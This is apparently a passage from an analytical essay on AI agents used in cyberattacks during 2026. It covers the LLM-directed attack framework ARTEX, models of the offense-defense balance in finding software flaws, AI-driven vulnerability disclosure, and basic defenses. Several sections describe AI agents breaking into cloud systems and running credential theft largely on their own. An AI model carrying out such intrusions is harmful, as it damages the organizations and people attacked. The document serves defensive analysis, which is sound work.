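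Google's analysts described attackers using AI more widely in 2026, though the extent depends on which uses are counted. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as moving to "industrial-scale" use of generative models, which covers any use, including help with writing. As late as September, the group saw only "forward leaning" attackers beginning to hand work to agents, according to its *ARTEX and Friends* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), published a month later. ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’* describes one such case, in which the attackers' agents broke into a cloud resource, then planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details, all in less than six hours.

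ARTEX is a penetration testing program directed by a language model. Penetration testing means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find its weak points. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) describes how a group known as Storm-0940 used ARTEX without permission against hundreds of organizations. In some cases, the group gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems, and with it much of an administrator's power, less than three hours after choosing the target.

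Three hours can leave enough time for human review. In Canale's simulation, people who reviewed every alert contained attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes. A staffed SOC that gets a clear alert in the first hour has time to act, but a company may not if its only analyst is asleep or its rules require a system's owner to agree to any isolation. The three hours also include finding a way in, so the part that a defender can observe from inside is shorter. But the figure describes the quickest cases, and the Canadian Centre considers much of the activity noisy enough for sophisticated defenders to detect, though it expects detection to get harder as the technology improves.

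Other attackers have used the same tool. A November alert from the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which criminals took personal information on about 67,000 people. In another case, attackers who had compromised a cloud backup service tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers. The FBI says the campaigns with ARTEX began by August 2026. The alert also repeats the figure of under three hours, which may be based on the same few intrusions.

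On November 30, CISA reported in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (CISA, 2026) that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar tools. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. CISA found that attackers were using the same techniques on the same flaws as before, but faster and against more organizations. It also saw them trying a wider variety of routes into each network.

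Official accounts describe a shift toward automated attacks but give few details about its scale. On December 5 the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described a move toward "largely automated cyberattacks". (Under an executive order, US agencies write "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence.) The FBI did not identify the agencies or the attackers, as Skinner (2026) noted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. A CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies had been breached, according to Greig (2026) in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. In Canada, Prime Minister Mark Carney confirmed that an AI-aided attack on the government had compromised data, according to Digital Journal's *Canada PM says data compromised in AI-enabled hack* (2026).

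Greig also lists recent breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Justice and several others. He doesn't claim that AI was behind all of them, and ordinary attacks have not stopped. Response firms told Reuters they estimate that there were between 30% and 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. That increase would coincide with the spread of ARTEX, but the firms sell help with breaches, and their range doesn't separate attacks that used AI from the rest.

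Whether any of these attacks ran entirely without people depends on where one draws the boundary. The TechRadar article from August described an intrusion that an agent had run alone. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) described an AI framework that had turned flaws into working attacks by itself. But the Canadian Centre wrote in October, and again in November, that attacks were not yet fully autonomous, because people still chose the targets, set the objectives and supervised. These accounts can all be true, because a person may choose a hundred targets and then leave the agents to work through them. How long a defender can give an analyst depends on whether any step between entry and damage has to wait for a human attacker, not on whether a person chose the targets beforehand. In the reported cases, fewer and fewer steps have to wait.

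Attackers can hit more targets without adding work for each defender. If a group attacks 500 companies instead of 50, each company still faces one intrusion. The extra work falls on organizations that serve many victims, such as response firms and CISA itself. A single SOC gets more alerts only if more groups attack it or each group tries more routes. CISA's remark about the variety of routes suggests that this is happening, but nobody has published a count of alerts per SOC to confirm it.

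### What a test on a practice network can show

Real attacks are not the only possible evidence. Researchers can also have a model attack a cyber range, a simulated company network built for practice. Suppose that a model broke into such a network without help in every run, at a cost of $200 a run. (This case is invented.)

How much a defender could learn from that depends on the test conditions. If the researchers had switched off the model's safeguards, a criminal would still have to get around them or find a model without any. If they had given the model a password to start with, a real intruder would first have to steal one.

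The most important factor in judging an attacker's speed is whether anyone is defending the network. On an undefended network, a slow agent that sets off every alarm succeeds as surely as a quick, quiet one. A test without defenders could show that a model can complete the whole attack sequence alone, but not that it would finish before an analyst stopped it.

The price would also affect the other half of the premise, the number of attacks. At $200 a run, a thousand attempts would cost $200,000. A ransomware group could still find that worthwhile even if only a few succeeded against defended networks. If attackers obtained a model this good, the attacks reported in the autumn of 2026 might be a poor guide to later ones.

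### Were attacks already this fast?

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, considers "machine speed" a marketing slogan. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, September 2026), he argues that attackers automated their work decades before language models existed.

The Morris worm of 1988 infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, and it reached almost every vulnerable system in less than ten minutes. WannaCry spread to between 3 and 16 million computers. According to Hutchins, an empty server connected to the internet today will probably receive hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts a day, some of them still from WannaCry.

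At Slammer's rate, one infected machine becomes about 130 within a minute. No analyst could have approved a response that quickly. If the first premise means only that some attacks move too fast for human review, it has been true since at least 2003 and does not depend on AI. Hutchins is right to complain about vendors who present this kind of speed as new.

He also points out that language models are slow, so nobody would use a chatbot to spread a worm. WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

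A worm spreads quickly because it repeats one method. WannaCry used the same flaw in the same file-sharing protocol on every machine it reached, and that method failed on machines without the flaw. In most intrusions, the attacker has to look around the first machine, work out which of the passwords on it might open something valuable, try one, and think again when it fails. Until recently a person had to do this work, so the intrusion moved at that person's pace.

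AI speeds up these steps. The Canadian Centre says that none of ARTEX's techniques are new, and that the change is the ability to link them together, automate them and repeat them across many targets. The FBI's signs of an AI-run attack include rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered credentials, neither of which occurs with a worm limited to a single technique.

A model's speed should therefore be compared with a human intruder's. As an invented example, suppose an intrusion takes 200 small decisions. A person who needs five minutes for each would take about 17 hours, plus sleep. A model that needs 20 seconds for each would take a little over an hour, and its owner can run many copies at once. Both are far slower than Slammer. But a SOC that reviews alerts every few hours could stop the person and would miss the model.

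An example from Hutchins weakens this reply somewhat. Emotet, a malicious program that had infected 1.6 million systems by early 2021, searched its victims' inboxes for unanswered messages and replied in their name. It did this without generative AI, so ordinary code can imitate some human judgment. But Emotet's programmers had to think of the trick beforehand, whereas an agent can respond to a network that nobody has described to it.

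### How many attackers use it

Finally, Hutchins claims that most criminals have not adopted generative AI. They want whatever is cheap, easy and good enough, and they can usually buy it as a service from other criminals. He thinks news coverage exaggerates AI's role in crime, because every attack with a trace of AI makes headlines and ordinary attacks do not. PromptLock, which the press called the first AI-powered ransomware, turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in an attack.

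Much of the public evidence that attackers are adopting AI is recent. People had copied ARTEX's source code more than 12,000 times by October 8, when its developer withdrew it, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026). By early November, researchers had found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told ITPro that one can now assume all attackers use AI "in some capacity".

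None of this quite contradicts Hutchins. Many of the people who copied ARTEX were probably curious, or were defenders who wanted to study it, and some of the exposed panels may belong to legitimate testers. The Canadian Centre estimates that ARTEX accounts for about 46% of the servers running AI-enabled attack tools, but this doesn't measure its share of all attacks. Hultquist's "some capacity" could mean using AI to write a better phishing email. Settling the matter would require knowing the proportion of all intrusions in which an agent did a substantial part of the work, and nobody has published that figure.

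His explanation for low adoption has held up less well than the claim. If criminals avoid AI because buying a finished tool is easier than building one with AI, they will adopt AI when somebody sells them a finished tool that uses it. The FBI's November alert mentions a commercial version called ARTEX PRO and describes the framework as usable by attackers with minimal technical expertise.

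## Whether faster discovery of software flaws favors attackers or defenders

AI that finds software flaws could relieve some of the pressure to deploy autonomous defenses, if defenders use it to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. A company that has already fixed a flaw doesn't have to decide whether a machine may isolate the affected server at night without human approval. But attackers can use the same tools, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats how to give defenders the advantage as an open question.

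### What the offense-defense balance measures

The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount spent on attack. If defenders must spend $3 million to offset $1 million spent on attack, attackers have the cost advantage.

The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from the study of war. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) starts from a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, who suggested comparing attack with defense either by how much each side gets for its investment or by how much a country gains by moving first. In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann treated the gain from moving first as a separate subject and defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Writers on cybersecurity later replaced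 territory with access to computers.

Rebecca Slayton argued in 2017 that there is no single balance between offense and defense in cyberspace, because the costs of each depend on organizational skill. Two hospitals may run the same software on the same budget, but if only one knows where all its servers are, only that one can patch them in a day. An attacker would need to spend much more to breach that hospital than the other.

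People also use "offense-defense balance" to mean different things. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) lists several, including the damage attacks do, how easily one side can coerce the other, and how difficult each side's work is. Lohn doubts that it is very useful to decide which side is ahead, since the goal is to push the balance toward defense either way. That seems right, but it leaves open whether attackers end up with more or fewer usable flaws if both sides get better at finding them.

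### More searching on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe answer this with a simple model. Attackers are looking for zero-days, which are flaws that the software's developers and users do not know about. The defender is everybody who wants to get flaws patched, taken together. Suppose a piece of software has *N* flaws and each side independently finds a share *x* of them. The attacker finds *N* × *x* flaws. The defender has found a share *x* of those too and fixes them, which leaves the attacker with:

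*N* × *x* × (1 − *x*)

If a program has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 10% of them at random, the attacker finds 10, the defender has fixed one of those, and 9 are left to exploit. If each side finds half, 25 are left, and if each finds 90%, 9 are left. More searching helps attackers at first because the two sides rarely find the same flaw in a large program. It helps defenders later because they have found nearly everything, leaving little for an attacker to find alone. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border. An army can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so building the other half more than doubles the wall's value.

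Some contests never come to favor the defender, because the defender cannot build a nearly complete defense. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of missile defense, each interceptor has some chance of missing. If interceptors stop 80% of the missiles aimed at a ship, 2 get through when 10 missiles face 10 interceptors, and 20 get through when 100 face 100.

The prediction for software depends on what share of the flaws each side has found, which until recently was probably very small. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to know about any particular flaw that a defender finds, so defensive searching hardly reduces the attackers' supply. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* includes an estimate by the security specialist Katie Moussouris that supports this, putting the overlap between attackers' and defenders' finds at 9% in young software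 and 0.8% in mature products. If the two sides search independently, the overlap is roughly the share of flaws that defenders have found, which would put both kinds of software at the low end of the curve, where more searching helps attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept Rescorla's point for low levels of effort but not for high ones.

Recent AI models may have moved software well along the curve. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models found 22 flaws that Mozilla patched in Firefox 148, and that a newer model found 271 old flaws patched in Firefox 150. If the 271 were already there during the earlier search, that search found at most 22 of 293, or about 8%. On CyberGym, an academic test of flaw-finding, language models went from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding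 service for open-source software* (2026). If both sides made the same progress on real software with 100 flaws, the number that the attacker finds and the defender misses would rise from 16 to 25, then fall to 13. But such a test can contain only known flaws, and nobody knows what share of the unknown ones a model would find.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumption that the two sides search independently is probably too pessimistic for defenders. Highly optimized tools may tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders fix more of the flaws that attackers find. Suppose each side finds half of 100 flaws, and the defender fixes all the flaws it finds. If 90% of the attacker's finds are also among the defender's, the attacker is left with 5 flaws, compared with 25 if the searches were independent. VulnCheck describes a case of overlap between researchers on the same side, in which a group called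 AISLE found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it.

Developers can introduce new flaws when they add features, and even when they fix old flaws. Lohn expects AI to give defenders more products to protect, and more complex ones, though it may also help developers design safer software. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that defenders would win decisively if their tools could find the great majority of flaws faster than developers introduced new ones, but they consider the short-term effect ambiguous.

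### When repairs lag behind

Their model also assumes that defenders fix whatever they find. Suppose instead that they fix only a share *q* of their finds before an attacker can use them. The attacker is then left with:

*N* × *x* × (1 − *qx*)

With 100 flaws, this gives:

| Share of flaws that each side finds | Flaws left to the attacker if defenders fix all their finds in time | If they fix 80% | If they fix 40% |
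|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 | 58 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 60 |

The number of flaws left to the attacker peaks when *x*, the share of flaws each side finds, reaches 1/(2*q*), where *q* is the share of their finds that defenders fix. If defenders fix 80%, the peak comes when each side finds 62.5% of the flaws. If they fix less than half, the formula puts the peak above 100%, so the number keeps rising and better discovery never starts to favor the defender, as in missile defense. At such low fix rates, overlap between the two sides' finds doesn't help much either. In the example with 90% overlap, the attacker has 5 flaws left if defenders fix everything they find, but 32 if they fix only 40%.

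The share of flaws that defenders fix is also likely to fall as they find more. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and its maintainers have time to fix only 20, however many are reported. Once each side finds more than 20, the attacker is left with 80% of the flaws it found, which is 40 when both sides find half and 72 when both find 90%. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) models patching this way, as a queue with limited capacity. It cites earlier work in which breaches increased even though both sides adopted AI equally, because the race between exploit and patch sped up. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), which also lets the number of attackers pursuing an unpatched flaw grow over time, concludes that defensive AI has to improve both discovery and patching. Both papers rely on mathematical models, as does *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026),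 whose simulation used synthetic data and, by its own account, doesn't measure the probability of a real break-in.

Maintainers who can repair only 20 flaws may still prevent most of the harm if they can tell which 20 attackers would want most. The count of remaining flaws then makes the danger look worse than it is.

Defenders can also benefit from a head start. Suppose they find 90% of 100 flaws while attackers still find only 10%. Attackers are left with 1 usable flaw if defenders fix everything they find, and about 6 if they fix 40% of it. Once attackers have equally good tools, those numbers rise to 9 and 58. A head start therefore helps little unless defenders use it to fix the flaws they find.

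### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to give defenders such a head start. On April 7, 2026, it began Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. (Open-source software is code that anyone may read and reuse, and volunteers maintain much of it.) Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reports that about 50 partners searched their own software and found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as serious, meaning of high or critical severity. Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, where it reported 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 as serious.

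Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were both real and serious. The model was good at finding flaws but often overrated their severity. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number. By convention, those who find a flaw give maintainers 90 days before publishing the details, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably missed some repairs. It also acknowledged that its reports were adding to the workload of people who were already overworked.

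By November the 90 days had long passed for the reports made by May. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the May totals for flaws of every severity, and Anthropic (2026) published new ones on November 2:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
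| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |

The patched share doubled but was still low. Many of the 5,087 reports were recent, so it is fairer to compare the 629 patches with the 1,596 flaws reported by May. Even if every patch fixed one of those flaws, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them in more than five months. The true share is probably lower, because some patches must have fixed flaws reported later. It could be higher if Anthropic missed many repairs, or if many of the May reports turned out to be duplicates. Still, these figures suggest that open-source maintainers take more than half a year to fix half of the flaws AI finds for them, and in the model that is too slow for better discovery to favor defenders.

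The reports also cover only some of the suspected flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 1,862 flaws to maintainers after such a review and another 3,225 without one. It calls human review the bottleneck, and says it and the firms have confirmed many flaws they have not had the capacity to report. An attacker with a similar model could find a flaw that maintainers cannot fix because they have not heard about it.

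### Doubts about the data

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the May figures. He wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

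Anthropic has since made some checks possible by publishing a hash, a string of characters computed from a flaw's details, for each flaw on its public list. When it later reveals the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed them. Outsiders still cannot tell whether an undisclosed flaw is real or important.

The rate of valid findings had risen to 94.2% by November, but it covers only the 17% of suspected flaws that outside firms had reviewed. It also includes flaws that were already known and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), so a flaw can count as valid even if reporting it makes nobody safer.

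VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical, counting 217 repairs rather than Anthropic's 629. It calculates that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September 8 and November 2 but only 15 repairs. *Glasswing* (2026), by the German technology site KIberblick, compares the two totals. VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" on Anthropic's public list, whereas Anthropic counted every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. The higher number is the better measure of repair. VulnCheck and Anthropic both have a commercial interest, so neither is neutral.

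On this list, Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a finding that matches another of its own. The more than 1,600 duplicates are therefore not evidence of what other people have found, though VulnCheck also cites them as a sign that others are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic waits, which would be good news for defenders.

VulnCheck's example of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, is more damaging to Anthropic. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service, curl's maintainers said 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated 6 as low severity and had yet to assess 9. One project proves little about all 680, and curl may have few flaws left to find. But reviewing the reports took time that the maintainers could not spend on repairs.

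Curl has changed its rules because of the number of reports it gets from all sources. Since October 26, it has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, hopes that more people will help assess and fix the flaws this way. More than 90% of the reports in recent years fell below high severity. Attackers can now read about these flaws before anyone has fixed them, but that seems acceptable when the flaws are minor.

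### Why companies repair their own code faster

Anthropic also sells a tool that companies use to scan their own code and draft fixes. In its first three weeks, companies used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic says this is because the companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and on coordination between whoever found the flaw and the maintainer.

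When a stranger reports a flaw to a volunteer maintainer, the volunteer has to reproduce it, judge whether it matters, write and test a fix, and agree on a publication date, perhaps after a day's work at another job. Anthropic or an outside firm has often already done some of this checking. In a company, the person who finds the flaw may sit next to the person who wrote the code. The company can decide for itself which flaws to ignore, pay people to fix the others, and keep the details private until a fix is ready.

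Large software makers quickly increased the number of flaws they patched. Oracle patched 1,449 flaws in its July 2026 update, up from 309 a year before, and Microsoft fixed a record 622 and credited AI with the increase, according to The Next Web (2026). These figures and the 2,100 don't show what share of flaws was fixed in time, because the companies did not publish how many they had found and left unfixed. Patch counts also don't measure quality, and a company that writes patches faster than it can test them may release faulty ones. But a company with paid engineers could plausibly fix well over half of the flaws it finds, in which case better discovery could eventually favor defense for that company.

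Companies also use a great deal of open-source code. Even if a bank fixes every flaw in its own programs, an attacker may still get in through a library that two volunteers maintain. The bank could pay for the library's upkeep, write a fix itself and offer it to the maintainers, or stop using the library.

### One hundred thousand CVEs

The public catalog of vulnerabilities shows that discovery has increased across all software. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by November 13. KIberblick reports that another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Lichtenberg cites a recount that found 17,049 in October alone, nearly four times the October 2025 total.

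AI probably accounts for much of this increase, but nobody can say exactly how much, because a CVE record doesn't have to show how somebody found the flaw. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people hunting for flaws with AI. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 of the year's CVEs, about 0.5%. Some of the increase comes from a change in record-keeping. In a comparison from the first half of the year, Gamblin attributed more than half of the growth to GitHub, a code-sharing site, because it was adding open-source flaws to the CVE list that it had previously listed only in its own database. Epoch AI tried to exclude noise by counting only flaws from 21 well-known organizations, such as Microsoft and Linux, and still found a sharp rise in serious ones.

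A doubling of the flaws in the catalog does not necessarily double the danger to defenders, because most of the flaws were already in the software and publication is the usual way to get them fixed. The recount that Lichtenberg cites found little growth in the number flagged as urgent, meaning those on CISA's list of exploited flaws or with a high predicted chance of exploitation. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that forecasters at FIRST, an association of incident response teams, had found the same in June. Their forecast for the total was much too low, however, since the year's count passed 66,000 with months to go.

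CISA's list supports the view that little has changed. CISA added an average of 18.9 flaws a month to the list over three years and 30 in August 2026, according to SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026). The August total was below the peak of 32 in March 2025.

Other counts of exploited flaws have grown. Google's analysts counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). That is about two-thirds more per month. VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit a steady 1.4% of CVEs, so the number of exploited flaws doubles when the number of CVEs does. KIberblick gives VulnCheck's total for 2026 as 1,363 by mid-November. VulnCheck had added only 495 in the first half of the year, so either exploitation increased sharply in the summer and autumn or the two figures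 measure different things. The total number of exploited flaws may therefore be growing even though the number that CISA lists is nearly flat.

None of these counts measures the attacker's number in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. CVEs record flaws that people have found and disclosed, and lists of exploited flaws record those that attackers have used and somebody has noticed, often late. Outsiders don't know how many unused zero-days attackers hold. In Security Boulevard's *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* (2025), Schneier says he can give only a vague answer when people ask who is winning. He recommends a framework by Jason Healey and Tarang Jain that sorts existing figures into threats, vulnerabilities and consequences and looks at trends. Most of the evidence for 2026 is about vulnerabilities, although consequences matter more.

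### Patches as instructions

Google's analysts found that attackers were mostly using flaws that had already been disclosed and patched, and did not attribute the rise in exploited flaws to a surge in new zero-days. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the patch changed, and work out from that how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. The analysts think AI may make this easier than searching for new flaws.

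Attackers can also benefit from flaws that defenders discover. Greig describes a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software that was found by an autonomous research agent from Hacktron AI. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven days.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves this out, because each side in it learns only from its own search. Suppose that defenders publish and patch everything they find, but one organization never installs the patches. Attackers can use any flaw on it that either side has found, and the number becomes:

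*N* × *x* × (2 − *x*)

An organization that never installs patches is vulnerable to flaws found by either attackers or defenders, because a published patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. If its software has 100 flaws and the two sides search independently, attackers can use 19 of them if each side finds 10%, 75 if each finds half, and 99 if each finds 90%. Better discovery therefore harms this organization at every level, even if the software's makers fix everything immediately. Real organizations are somewhere between this extreme and the ideal of installing every patch before attackers can exploit the flaw.

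### Organizations that barely invest in defense

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argue that many companies, which they call trailing-edge organizations, are close to the bad extreme. These companies depend on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to install patches promptly. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey which found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. In the BeyondTrust case, six groups were exploiting the flaw after one week.

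Murphy and Stone contrast them with leading-edge organizations such as Google, which search for flaws in other companies' products as well as their own and can change their defenses quickly. For these companies, it matters whether a dollar spent on defense achieves more than a dollar spent on attack. Discussions of the balance usually assume that the defender will spend the money, but if it doesn't, the attacker wins regardless of how much defense the money could have bought.

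Spending little on security may have been reasonable until now. Murphy and Stone think a shortage of skilled attackers limited the number of attacks more than a shortage of vulnerable companies did. In a hypothetical case, breaking into a small manufacturer takes a criminal two weeks of work worth $10,000 and brings in $4,000 on average. The attack would lose money even if the company's defenses were weak. If an AI agent can do it for $200, the attack becomes profitable, although the company's software and defenses haven't changed. Cheaper attacks could therefore hurt such companies even if AI didn't help attackers find new flaws.

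Small companies that use Apple's devices or keep their data on Google's servers get some of the benefit of those firms' spending, as Murphy and Stone acknowledge. A company could benefit more by replacing an old in-house server with a service that someone else patches. But many small companies have custom programs that no supplier maintains, and Murphy and Stone expect them to invest more only after attacks have done substantial damage.

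Better discovery of flaws is therefore likely to widen the gap between organizations. It can help a company that fixes its own code within days and harm one that takes months to install other people's patches, even if both use the same software. An average across the two companies would hide this difference, which supports Slayton's objection that the balance depends on organizational skill.

### Cost and the case for unattended action

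Suppose a bank has to spend $5 to offset every $1 attackers spend. The bank may need a larger budget, but that ratio alone doesn't justify letting a machine isolate its servers without approval. That decision depends on the action threshold and on how likely the bank's alerts are to be real.

The balance between attackers and defenders can affect those numbers. Suppose easier attacks triple the share of raw alerts that are real, from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The detector from the earlier example, with its 0.2% false-positive rate, would then be right about 12% of the time instead of 5%. That is above the 10% threshold for isolation against the fast intruder but below the 50% threshold against the slow one. The bank can measure this change by counting its own real alerts, without knowing which side has the advantage across the internet.

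Defenders who can fix most flaws before attackers exploit them might have less reason to let AI respond to attacks autonomously. If a bank patches so well that break-ins become very rare, a system that automatically isolates servers it flags as compromised will mostly disconnect healthy ones.

Because human review limits how fast people can report and fix flaws, defenders may want to let machines send the reports, write the patches and install them unattended. The delay alone doesn't measure the errors that review prevents. Outside firms rejected about 6% of the findings they reviewed in Project Glasswing, and curl's maintainers rejected most of the unreviewed findings they had assessed. There is also usually more time to check a patch than to contain an intruder. Anthropic found that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so an engineer who spends an hour reading the patch adds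 little delay. Reading 5,000 patches would take one person about two and a half years, and a company or foundation could pay for more reviewers to do that work.

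## Whether speed has to be met with autonomy

The second premise of the argument is that only machines acting without approval can respond in time. This assumes that the response comes after the attack has begun. Isolating a server or disabling a stolen account does come afterward, and has to be done before the intruder gets further. But other defenses are in place beforehand. In 2003, for example, a computer that could not receive SQL Slammer's traffic was safe from the worm, however quickly it was spreading elsewhere.

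Preparation raises the action threshold by reducing *L*, the damage an intruder does while an analyst reviews the alert. Suppose the fast intruder in the earlier example reaches nine servers during the review and does $450,000 of damage. If the company divides its network so that the intruder can reach only one, *L* falls to $50,000, and the threshold for isolating a server rises from 10% to 50%. An agent whose alerts are real 32% of the time is then no longer ready to deploy, even though neither the agent nor the attacker has changed.

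### Old remedies

Marcus Hutchins argues in his MalwareTech post that the defenses that stop even the fastest attacks are not new and that "absolutely none of them require AI". *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a reply on the security blog flyingpenguin, lists Hutchins's remedies as Credential Guard, LAPS, segmentation, automatic quarantine and credential rotation.

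Most of these measures make it harder for an intruder to get from one machine to the next. Older versions of Windows kept login secrets in the memory of an ordinary system process, where an intruder who controlled the machine could copy them. Credential Guard moves them into a process that the rest of the operating system cannot read, according to Microsoft's *How Credential Guard works*. Companies often set the same local administrator password on all their machines at installation, and Microsoft warns that an intruder who steals it from one machine can control the others. LAPS gives the account on each machine its own random password. Segmentation divides a network into zones and restricts the traffic between them. Rotation regularly replaces passwords and keys so stolen copies stop working.

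Automatic quarantine differs from the other items on Hutchins's list because it is a form of defensive autonomy, even though it needs no AI. The list therefore supports his claim that defenders don't have to fight AI with AI, but it doesn't show that a person can approve every response.

The flyingpenguin post accepts the remedies but disputes Hutchins's evidence. It objects that he trusts the security company CrowdStrike's figures for breakout time (29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest) but rejects its figure on attacks that use AI, which comes from the same data. It also says he leaves out an amateur in Addis Ababa who used commercial AI models to breach at least fourteen companies. The remedies don't depend on who is right, because a password that opens only one machine is no use on the next, whether a person or an AI agent stole it.

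Others in the industry give similar advice. Experts interviewed for Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) thought that many companies could defend themselves adequately with basics such as tighter account controls and better patching. The article is only about doing without the most advanced models, though, and one expert recommends using cheaper ones to look for flaws. In August, Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* described security chiefs with new budgets who could not decide what to buy. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, told them that there is no "AI easy button" and they should start with the fundamentals. His fundamentals include detecting and responding to attacks, so he was not suggesting that prevention is enough. Geller's *Don't let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials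 and executives warn* (2026) reported a view closer to Hutchins's, that simple attacks still do far more harm than anything involving AI.

### What preparation buys

How much time a control buys depends on the stage of the intrusion that it affects.

| Defense | Stage affected | Effect on the time available for review |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | Entry with a stolen password | Closes this route, so there is nothing to review |
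| Memory-safe code | Entry through a flaw | Removes one class of flaws and leaves the others |
| Least privilege | Spread | Adds the time an intruder needs to find a more powerful account |
| Network segmentation | Spread | Adds the time an intruder needs to get from one zone to another |
| Offline backups | Damage | Adds no time, but makes encryption and deletion less costly |

Few studies measure how well advice of this kind works. The best collection is *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), which reviews 18 studies comparing the defenses of real organizations or users with their security outcomes. In a study of Microsoft accounts, multi-factor authentication, which requires some proof of identity besides a password, reduced the risk of compromise by 99%. Google found that checks tied to a user's device prevented 94% of attacks that began with phishing and 76% of targeted attacks.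 A phishing-resistant login should do better still, because its key works only on the genuine website, even if an employee is fooled by a fake one.

The results for whole companies are much less impressive. The insurance broker Marsh compared its clients' use of eleven controls with their cyber insurance claims. Multi-factor authentication had the weakest association with fewer claims, a factor of 1.44. The factor was 2.92 for managing privileged accounts, a form of least privilege, and 5.58 for hardening, which means removing unneeded services and tightening settings. Taken literally, these factors mean that a company with a 10% chance of making a claim would have a 6.9% chance with multi-factor authentication, 3.4% with privileged account management and 1.8% with hardening. Multi-factor authentication may fall so far short of 99% here because an intruder needs only one of the few accounts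 a company forgot to protect.

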